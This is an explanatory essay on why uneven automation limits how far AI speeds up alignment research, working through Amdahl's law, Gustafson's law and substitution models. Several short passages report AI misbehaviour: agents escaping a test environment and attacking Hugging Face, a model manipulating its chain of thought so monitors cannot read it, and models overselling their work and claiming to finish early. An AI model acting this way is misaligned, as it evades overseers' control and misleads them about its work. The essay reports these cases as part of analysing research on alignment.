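# How uneven automation limits the speedup of AI alignment research

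## What alignment research consists of and why its speed matters

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it is testing, and some is engineering, such as changing how researchers train a language model so that it lies less or resists misuse. Other work is closer to neuroscience or philosophy, such as trying to infer a model's aims from its internal workings or to define an aligned system. The hardest problem concerns systems that do not exist yet. Current training methods rely on people to judge a model's output, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves.

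AI companies plan to hand much of this research to AI systems. These systems already write code and run experiments far faster than people, but they are weaker at deciding what is worth testing and interpreting the results. The overall speedup depends heavily on the parts of the research that AI does badly.

### One project, from question to conclusion

Suppose a small team, working without AI help, wants to make a language model less deceptive. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes projects of this kind, and their design illustrates the steps.

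The team first has to decide to work on deception. Chen and colleagues list nine other failures worth fixing, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), and working on one leaves less time for the rest. Deciding which failure to work on is part of *choosing directions*, and the team will face the same choice whenever a method stalls.

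*Problem formulation* turns the worry into a question that an experiment can answer. Chen and colleagues define deception narrowly, as stating under pressure something that the model privately knows to be false, so a model that repeats a common error doesn't count. They measure this behaviour with public benchmarks such as MASK. They must also decide what would count as failure even if the score went up. A model that declines every question never lies, so they reject any method that significantly lowers the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. All these scores are proxies for alignment, which nobody can measure directly. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing such proxies is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

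For *literature synthesis*, the team reads what others have tried, on which models and with what success, and works out which methods might carry over. The next stage is *coding and running experiments*, which looks like most of the job to an onlooker. Someone writes the program that builds the training data, then trains the model, runs the benchmarks, finds the bug that invalidated the first results, and starts again. A project has many of these rounds, though each one is short with a small model. Chen and colleagues allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on a single data-centre chip.

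*Interpreting results* means finding out why a score improved. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned the style of the tests. To find out which, Chen and colleagues hold out one benchmark during development, test the trained model with Petri (an automated audit that stages multi-turn adversarial conversations), and try the same method on larger models. Even if the method passes these checks, researchers must still judge whether a fix on a model with two billion parameters is good evidence about a system that millions of people use.

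These five components overlap. An odd result may send the team back to its definition of deception, and a paper that someone finds late can make a month of work useless. The mix also varies, and conceptual research on what alignment means may involve no experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead divides research into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). These match the five components fairly well, except that reporting findings is a separate phase.

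### The plan to automate it

The plan to automate alignment research is older than the AI systems that could carry it out. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" rather than align a superintelligence directly. It would stress-test its methods, partly by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them, and then run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the idea as handing over as many alignment tasks as possible to an automated system.

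This approach is attractive because its first step is much smaller than its last. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, argued again in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They will still be able to understand its work, since it is in their own field. And if people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, so could such a model.

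Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe the plan as a chain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), though they doubt it is safe. AI agents of one generation help people gather evidence on whether the next generation is safe to use. That generation then joins the workforce and does the same for its successor. Early in the chain, people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Late in the chain, agents propose whole new lines of research, and people act more like a funding body that reads the reports on its grants.

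In late 2026 the companies are still in the early part of the chain. Leike reported in January that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the research code, running standard training and evaluation jobs mostly alone, and doing most of the transcript reading. By August, Chen and colleagues had Claude agents searching the literature and devising and testing fixes, with gains on all ten failures they studied. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

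OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI described its goal more narrowly in 2023, when its Superalignment team was to build an automated alignment researcher. The system it now plans is for AI research in general, and OpenAI says it can also work on alignment.

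### Keeping pace with capabilities research

How fast alignment research needs to go depends on the speed of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. AI speeds up both. Cotton-Barratt points out that empirical alignment research and capabilities research require very heavily overlapping abilities from an agent. An agent that halves the time one takes will tend to halve the time the other takes, so alignment research doesn't speed up relative to capabilities research.

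Alignment research may well lose some ground to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure their progress by training a model, scoring it on a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a model will do something harmful once deployed, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can safely measure this in advance. Leike is more hopeful. He lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress, including automated audits of finished models, and he thinks carefully written scoring rules could probably extend the list.

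Alignment work also grows as models improve, because old methods stop working on better models. Developers have caught misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September 2026, can manipulate its chain of thought, and that models can complete some complex tasks without writing one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

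If capabilities research slowed down, alignment research would not need to move as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) supports having the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up, but the company expects to use that option only if rival developers verifiably do the same. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. When it later restricted work with Astra on security grounds, computing power moved to other models, and the total used for this kind of training hardly changed. Restricting a single model therefore gives alignment research little extra time to catch up. Companies that plan to continue frontier development need alignment research to speed up. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably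 mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's summary of the study by Chen and colleagues, gives this as the reason for automating it.

### Jagged competence, crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

AI helps with some components of alignment research more than others, because it is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder to a person.

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the starting speed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the starting speed. This comparison is more informative than the figure of 52 itself, which depends on how inefficient the starting program was.

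Anthropic also measured how well models choose the next step in a research session. It showed them real sessions up to a decision point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the model's answer against the researcher's choice. At 129 moments chosen because the researcher had gone off on a detour, the judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher's move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The first sample is biased toward the models and the second toward the researchers, whose strong moves left little room for improvement. Still, neither result is close to Claude's lead over people in the speed test.

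Models can also be poor at reporting on their own work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He says this happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on work that a program cannot easily check. His account is based on his own experience rather than on measurement.

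In 2024, Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues build on this distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Many tasks fall in between. Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

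In the deception project, most of the coding is crisp, since the program either runs and produces a score or does not. Choosing directions, formulating the problem and interpreting the results are mostly fuzzy, and literature synthesis falls in between. But even writing the scoring code involves deciding how to treat an evasive answer, which is a judgement about what deception is. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, where agents that attack a model to find its faults have to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read each transcript.

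### The bottleneck argument

AI speeds up some components of alignment research far more than others. Once the fast components take almost no time, the slow ones take up nearly all of a project's remaining time. Speeding up the fast components further then barely shortens the project, so the components that AI helps least limit the overall speedup.

Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, and both companies accept it. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as Claude has written more of it. But Anthropic still expects each researcher to direct far more work than before, even if Claude never acquires research taste, the skill of telling which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

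The ceiling on the speedup is low enough to matter only if the slow components took up a good part of the working time before AI arrived. Leike doubts that they did. He wrote in January 2026 that decisions based on taste take "only a very small fraction" of the time his team spends on alignment research. But he may be counting only the moments when somebody visibly makes a decision. One reader commented on his essay that the entire workflow involves fuzzy judgement, even in choosing what to plot and which patterns to flag. If so, judgement takes up more of the time than a count of visible decisions would suggest.

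Uneven automation limits the speedup only if AI also stays weak at these components for long enough to matter, and Anthropic thinks it may not. Research taste could be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. When researchers had taken a detour, the company's best model suggested the better next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

Another assumption behind the argument is that abundant automated work cannot substitute for scarce judgement. Leike suggests that it sometimes can, if researchers let models try many things that a researcher with good taste would skip, filter the findings, and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. This would get around a shortage of taste at the start of a project, but the project would then depend more on the filtering, which itself requires judgement about results.

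Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips could limit research first. OpenAI names computing power as another limit, one that may grow more important as the others ease. If experiments spend most of their time waiting for chips, a model with better judgement would speed up research mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed.

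## The arithmetic of a partly automated project

How much AI speeds up a whole project depends on what share of the time each component took before AI and how many times faster AI makes that component. Amdahl's law combines these quantities to give the overall speedup.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the popular view that large gains in computing could now come only from joining many processors together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. These steps appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed them up. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit such a machine to between five and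 seven times the speed of a single processor.

His paper contained no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction p of that time goes on work that somebody learns to do s times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p. The faster part now takes p/s. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

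S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches its ceiling, 1/(1 − p). Amdahl's range of five to seven fits this formula, since halving the housekeeping to 20% gives a ceiling of five and a share of about 14% gives seven.

The ceiling on the speedup stays low until p is very close to 1. Doing half of the work instantly makes the whole job twice as fast, and doing 90% instantly makes it ten times as fast. The ceiling rises to 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. In 2023, Leike told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, since output could then grow as much as a thousandfold.

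Leike was counting tasks, however, whereas the law uses the share of time they take. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, of which 99 take an hour each and the last takes 11 hours. An AI system that does the 99 short tasks instantly has automated 99% of the tasks, but it makes the project only ten times faster, cutting it from 110 hours to 11.

For a project with several components, the same reasoning gives a sum. If component i has time share f_i and speedup s_i, it now takes f_i/s_i, and

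S = 1 / Σ(f_i/s_i)

where the shares add up to 1. A component that AI doesn't help has a speedup of 1, and one that AI slows down has a speedup below 1.

### An example with five components

The figures in this table are illustrative. They describe a project that took 100 hours before AI help.

| Component | Hours before | Speedup | Hours now | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | 45 | 20 | 2.25 | 7% |
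| Literature synthesis | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3% |
| Problem formulation | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | 30% |
| Choosing directions | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30% |
| Interpreting results | 20 | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Whole project | 100 | 3.0 | 33.25 | 100% |

The project runs about 3.0 times faster. An ordinary average of the five speedups, weighted by the hours each task took before automation, is almost 11. It overstates the gain because even a large speedup on coding can't save more than the 45 hours that coding took.

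Formulation, choosing directions and interpretation took 45 of the original 100 hours, and they now take up about 90% of the time. Further progress on coding would therefore speed up the project only slightly. Even if coding became instantaneous, the project would still take 31 hours, for an overall speedup of about 3.2. Doubling the speed of interpretation again, from 2 to 4 times its original speed, would save five hours and give a speedup of about 3.5. The gain from a small improvement is roughly proportional to the component's share of the new total time. Making coding 10% faster speeds up this project by about 0.6%, while the same improvement in interpretation speeds it up by nearly 3%.

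The result is just as sensitive to the time shares. Leike thinks decisions based on taste take very little of his team's time. Suppose coding had taken 75 of the 100 hours, literature synthesis 10, formulation 5, choosing directions 2 and interpretation 8. With the same five speedups, this project would run about 7.1 times faster. So two researchers who agree about how good AI is at each component could still disagree by more than a factor of two about the overall speedup, because they classify a researcher's hours differently.

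### When a slow task matters

A project takes at least as long as any one of its components, so component k on its own limits the speedup to s_k/f_k. This bound depends on the time share as much as on the speedup, so it is too loose to say, as people sometimes do, that the slowest component sets the speed of the whole. In the table, AI does not help with choosing directions at all, so the bound from that component is 1/0.10, or 10. Interpretation goes twice as fast as before but had twice the time share, so its bound is also 10, as is the bound from formulation. Together, the three components take 30 hours, which limits the project's speedup to about 3.3 however fast the rest becomes.

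A task that AI barely speeds up hardly matters if it takes a tiny share of a researcher's time. If she spends 0.1% of her time on expense forms and AI can't help with them, the forms limit her overall speedup to 1,000, so she would not notice them at a speedup of three.

Even small tasks that AI doesn't accelerate matter when the projected speedup is very large. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, assumed that AI would speed up AI research by factors of 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 as it passed successive levels of ability. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post from April 2025, objected that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. For an overall speedup of 25, the tasks AI doesn't accelerate can take up at most 4% of the original working time. For a speedup of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a working year of 2,000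 hours.

The same writer withdrew this objection in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, after readers pointed out that the forecast defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that beats people at every research activity, including whichever one would otherwise have been the bottleneck. Under that definition, no slow component remains to limit the speedup, and the remaining disagreement is over how long it will take to build such a system. The writer still found the largest speedup factors hard to believe, partly because nobody had published a full list of the activities that go into making a new model.

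### One researcher and a staffed team

The sum in Amdahl's law applies to a single researcher who does every step in turn, or a team that works on one project together and waits for each step to finish. Many organisations instead have specialists at each stage who handle several projects at once, so the stage with the least capacity determines how many projects the organisation can finish.

Suppose a team has 20 people and each of its projects needs one person-year of work, divided as in the table. Without AI help, the team finishes 20 projects a year, with nine people coding, two reading the literature, three formulating problems, two choosing directions and four interpreting results. If each stage then gets its speedup from the table and everyone stays in the same role, the coders could handle 400 projects a year and the interpreters 40. But the two people choosing directions can still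 handle only 20, so the team still finishes 20. Each project may pass through the other stages much faster, but the coders have nothing to do for most of the year.

The team finishes more projects when people move to the slow components. With about six people on each of the three slow components and the remaining two sharing the coding and the literature, the team can finish about 60 projects a year. That is three times as many as before, which matches Amdahl's formula. Leike told Filan that he expected this kind of movement, with people concentrating more and more on the tasks they had not handed over to AI.

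A good engineer may not be a good judge of research directions. If none of the nine coders can learn to judge them, the team stays at 20 projects a year unless it hires someone who can. A staffed team can therefore do worse than Amdahl's law predicts while its people are in the wrong roles, and it can do better than predicted only by changing the speedups or the work itself.

### A thousand years of work in a week

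Leike also told Filan that if AI systems began to improve very rapidly, a good way to keep up would be to have automated alignment researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), applies Amdahl's law to the low end of this range. A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so doing that much work in one week is a speedup of about 52,000. Even if the AI system does everything else instantly, the part that people still do can make up at most 1/52,000, or about 0.002%, of the project's original time. In a project that used to fill a working year, a person could contribute a little over two minutes, and less if the automated part takes any time.

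This calculation assumes that one person does all the human work. Leike was talking about an amount of work, and an organisation can assign several people to the part that AI can't do. If 500 people shared it, they could do 500 weeks of work in each calendar week, and the human share could rise to almost 1%. That is still very small, but a far less absurd requirement than two minutes a year.

Adding people or AI systems to a project helps only if the work can be divided between them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. In AI research, parts of a training run likewise have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and a million AI researchers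 are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start from the same context and share their records instantly, but copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr. He does not know how tight these limits are, and he proposes measuring them by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time.

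The Alignment Forum post also describes a case its writer found more realistic, in which AI systems write complete papers, with experiments and graphs, and people read and evaluate them. If a paper would have taken a person 100 hours to write and takes one hour to evaluate, the speedup is at most 100. Each reader could then oversee about two years' worth of one person's research every week.

### Time spent checking

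In that case checking is the only human work left, and it alone sets the limit. The table left it out. To include it, let v_i be the time people spend checking AI output in component i, as a fraction of the time the component took before AI help. The formula becomes

S = 1 / Σ f_i(1/s_i + v_i)

and no component can go more than 1/v_i times faster. Suppose that checking the code and the experiments takes a tenth of the time people once spent producing them. This adds 4.5 hours to the project in the table, twice as long as the coding itself now takes. The overall speedup falls from 3.0 to about 2.6, and even instantaneous coding would raise it only to 2.8. Anyone who uses this formula with real data has to know how the speedups came about. If a researcher timed a task from the first instruction to an accepted result, the speedup already includes the checking, and adding v_i would count it twice.

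How much checking a project needs depends on how often the AI system makes mistakes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates this for long chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it almost never will. To keep an 80% chance that a stretch of work is free of errors, a person must check after about 22 steps in the 99% case and after 4 steps in the 95% case. More reliable agents can go longer between checks, but at any given reliability, a project twice as long needs twice as many checks. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent catches none of them itself, and that a person who checks will see the error. The last assumption is doubtful in alignment research because, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, many tasks have no clear criteria for success.

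People also have to tell the AI system what they want, correct its mistakes and divide the work into pieces it can handle. Liang adds these tasks to checking and assumes that the effort each takes grows in proportion to the size of the project. In his simulations, the agent has no earlier knowledge to guide 30% of its decisions, so a person has to specify what is wanted for each of them. Human effort per decision is 0.84 with a weaker agent and 0.36 with a stronger one that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of its own, where 1 is the effort of specifying one decision. Nearly all of the saving comes from correcting mistakes, which drops from about 0.49 to 0.04. Specification stays at 0.30 and makes up most of the remaining effort.

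As Liang says, the results of these simulations follow from their assumptions and are not evidence about real research. The most doubtful assumption is that the share of unfamiliar decisions stays fixed while the agent works. He notes that if an agent learned its user's intentions during a project, human effort could grow much more slowly than the project. Still, the model includes a demand on human time that is easy to overlook. Better agents need less correction, but they don't reduce the time a person needs to decide what to ask for.

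### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the job's size is fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that this is almost never true in practice. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the running time went on serial work, which extra processors can't speed up. With those shares, Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021.

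The explanation is that scientists with a faster machine rarely run the old simulation in less time. They run a more detailed one in about the same time. The extra detail enlarges the parallel part of the work, while loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before. Let s′ be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine and N the number of processors. A single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N units of time to do what the parallel machine does in one unit, so

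scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With s′ at 0.4% and 1,024 processors, this gives about 1,020. The two laws are consistent, because the enlarged simulation would spend only about 0.0004% of its time on serial work if it ran on a single processor. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives about 1,020. Gustafson argued that users choose larger jobs when machines improve.

Alignment researchers can make the same choice. Instead of finishing the old project in a third of the time, the team in the deception example could test its method on more models, repeat each experiment with different random starting points, or look at several kinds of deception. Coding takes so little time in the table that doubling the number of experiments adds only 2.25 hours to a 33.25-hour project, or about 7%, as long as the extra results need no extra reading. If interpretation also doubles, the project grows by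 12.25 hours, or 37%. Serial work in Gustafson's simulations did not grow with the size of the problem, so his reply applies to alignment research only to the extent that the time spent on human judgement also stays fixed as projects grow.

Gustafson's law probably applies to some alignment research. If researchers already know how to examine one part of a model and need to repeat the procedure millions of times, they can do more of it without making many new judgements. A reader of *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* called this "easy mode", and contrasted it with setting an AI system to work on alignment when nobody knows what a solution would look like. Liang similarly thinks the law applies to AI agents that take on more routine problems in the same time, but not to exploration at the frontier. Even for routine work, a company that must decide by Friday whether to release a model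 can run more tests, but someone still has to interpret the results before it can decide.

Automation can also reduce the amount of work a project needs. *AI 2027* describes an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out took half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two. But if the system chose so well that the project needed only a third as many experiments, and did the other half of the work instantly, the project would go six times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts that this could happen when two factors multiply each other, but argues that AI research consists of many different activities and that good choices will not make up for all of them.

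Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of bottlenecks as a quantity to measure, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them. Amdahl's law assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs a fixed amount of each component and extra experiments cannot replace an hour of judgement. How far experiments can replace judgement in practice depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

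## When more of one kind of work can replace another

If experiments took almost no effort, a team that used to run 50 for each decision about what to try next would probably run more of them and spend less time thinking before each one. Amdahl's law assumes that the team would still run 50.

In the deception project, a researcher might suspect that the model lies under pressure because its training examples reward agreeable answers. She can test that idea with one training run. A team without the idea could instead train the model on a hundred variations of the data and keep the version with the best honesty score. If both find the same fix, the team has used more experiments in place of a good hypothesis.

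Economists call inputs *substitutes* when more of one can easily make up for less of another, and *complements* when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Training runs and the definition of deception are closer to complements. The team can't find out whether its definition is sensible by doing more runs, and a hundred runs scored against a bad definition are hardly more useful than one.

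### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose experiments become 10% faster and judgement does not. At σ = 0, a team that uses its time well runs the same number of experiments per judgement as before. At σ = 0.5 it runs about 5% more, at σ = 1 it runs 10% more, and at σ = 2 it runs about 21% more. Two kinds of work are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

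Economists often combine inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that σ keeps the same value however much the inputs change. If q_i is the amount of component i and a_i is a weight for its importance, research output is

Y = [Σ a_i q_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out how much output rises when AI speeds up some tasks and people then divide their time in the best way. He works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His derivation has two groups of tasks, and the same reasoning for several components gives

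uplift = [Σ f_i s_i^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

where f_i and s_i are the time shares and speedups from before. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 it approaches a weighted geometric mean, in which each speedup is raised to the power of its time share and the results are multiplied together. The formula gives an uplift in output because a team that changes its mix of work is no longer doing the same project faster. It is getting more research out of the same hours.

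For the 100-hour project with five components, the results are as follows.

| σ | Uplift | Uplift if coding became instantaneous | Time spent on formulation, choosing directions and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 73% |
| 1 | 5.9 | no limit | 45% |
| 2 | 10.7 | no limit | 7% |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 increases the uplift by about a third but doubles what the team could gain from perfect coding. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, because enough code and experiments can make up for any shortage of judgement. For very large speedups, whether σ is below 1 matters more than its exact value.

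At σ = 0.5, the team runs about nine times as many experiments in its 100 hours as it used to, and makes about twice as many decisions about direction. An amount of research equal to one old project then involves more than twice as many experiments as that project did, and half as many decisions. At σ = 1, it would involve more than three times as many experiments and about a sixth as many decisions. Assuming σ = 1 therefore means assuming that this research would be just as valuable as the old project.

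For small speedups, the choice of σ hardly matters. Cunningham calculates that making half of a person's work 10% faster raises output by 4.8% at σ = 0 and 5.0% at σ = 2. But if a tenth of the work becomes five times faster, the gain is 8.7% at σ = 0 and 40% at σ = 2. These figures use time shares from before AI help. If the faster tasks instead take a tenth of the time after AI help, the gain is 40% at σ = 0 and 8.7% at σ = 2. An estimate based on a survey of how researchers spend their time now could therefore be badly wrong.

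Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant σ when speedups are large. If somebody found a cheap way to turn lead into gold, people would start making all sorts of things out of gold, but only once its price had fallen a long way, so their behaviour at today's price would be a poor guide. Experiments may work the other way round, with the first few extra runs saving a researcher a lot of thought and the ten-thousandth saving almost none.

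### Weak links

Economists who model automation often set σ below 1 and call the tasks weak links, because the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, trace the idea to work by Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011. In 1967, William Baumol made the related observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow-growing productivity, including many services, expand. Coding shrinks similarly in the example, from 45% of the team's time to 20% at σ = 0.5.

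*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to research. In its model, machines do some of the tasks that produce new ideas and people do the rest. If the machines' share of tasks stays fixed, the number of researchers eventually limits research output, however much machinery accumulates. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so human effort per task grows exponentially. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

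Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had still improved at the rate they did. The estimate depends on a history of automated tasks that Jones and Tonetti compiled by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

They set σ at 0.3 for the economy, based partly on evidence from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses spend on computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. With σ at 0.3, making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 18%. This calculation holds the rest of the economy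 fixed, so the gain would be larger if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

### A ceiling that rises

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes that movement of people in a model of AI research to avoid a flaw in simpler models, which add up researchers as if quantity could always replace quality. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

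Tadepalli's model describes a company with L human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI agents. People can do every research task, but the agents can do only a share α of them, and he calls this share *capability*. *Efficiency* is how much work the agents get done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Multiplying efficiency by the available computing power gives the size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers. The company then assigns people and agents to tasks to produce as much research as possible.

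Suppose the AI workforce is unlimited. People leave the tasks that agents can do and concentrate on the remaining 1 − α, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human work. If agents can do 90% of the tasks, that is a factor of 10. At σ = 0 there is no further gain, and the result is the ceiling from Amdahl's law. If σ is above 0, plentiful AI work also makes up for some of the scarce human work, which multiplies the gain by (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Together the two effects give

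maximum research = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times what the researchers could do alone if σ = 0, and 100 times if σ = 0.5. It is about 370 times if σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Nobody has measured σ, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.61 increases the ceiling almost fourfold.

A company also needs a very large AI workforce to get near such a ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and 90% automation, agents equivalent to ten researchers per person multiply output by about 11. The equivalent of a hundred researchers per person multiplies it by 55, and a thousand by about 93. If efficiency stops improving, the ceiling hardly matters because the company never gets close to it.

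Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. For research to keep accelerating despite this, both the AI workforce and the ceiling must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. In his model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but the acceleration can continue if that share shrinks fast enough.

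To estimate how fast the human-only share of work shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with 50% success. On METR's tests, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, he finds that doubling research effort cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5.

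At σ = 0.61, that raises the ceiling about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The AI workforce grows by only 1.07 doublings, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed one doubling in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In 37% only the workforce falls short, in 7% only the ceiling does, and in 7% both do. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because his inputs are too uncertain for that. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

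His central estimate for the ceiling depends most on the human-only share continuing to shrink, and requires little substitution. With σ at 0 and his other central figures unchanged, the ceiling would still rise by about 1.35 doublings for each doubling of effort.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise conclude from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent a runaway acceleration. They add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard and how strongly they will hold back the rest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that stalls when the parts AI helps less become the bottleneck. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain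 on an index of AI capabilities has raised research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration would need.

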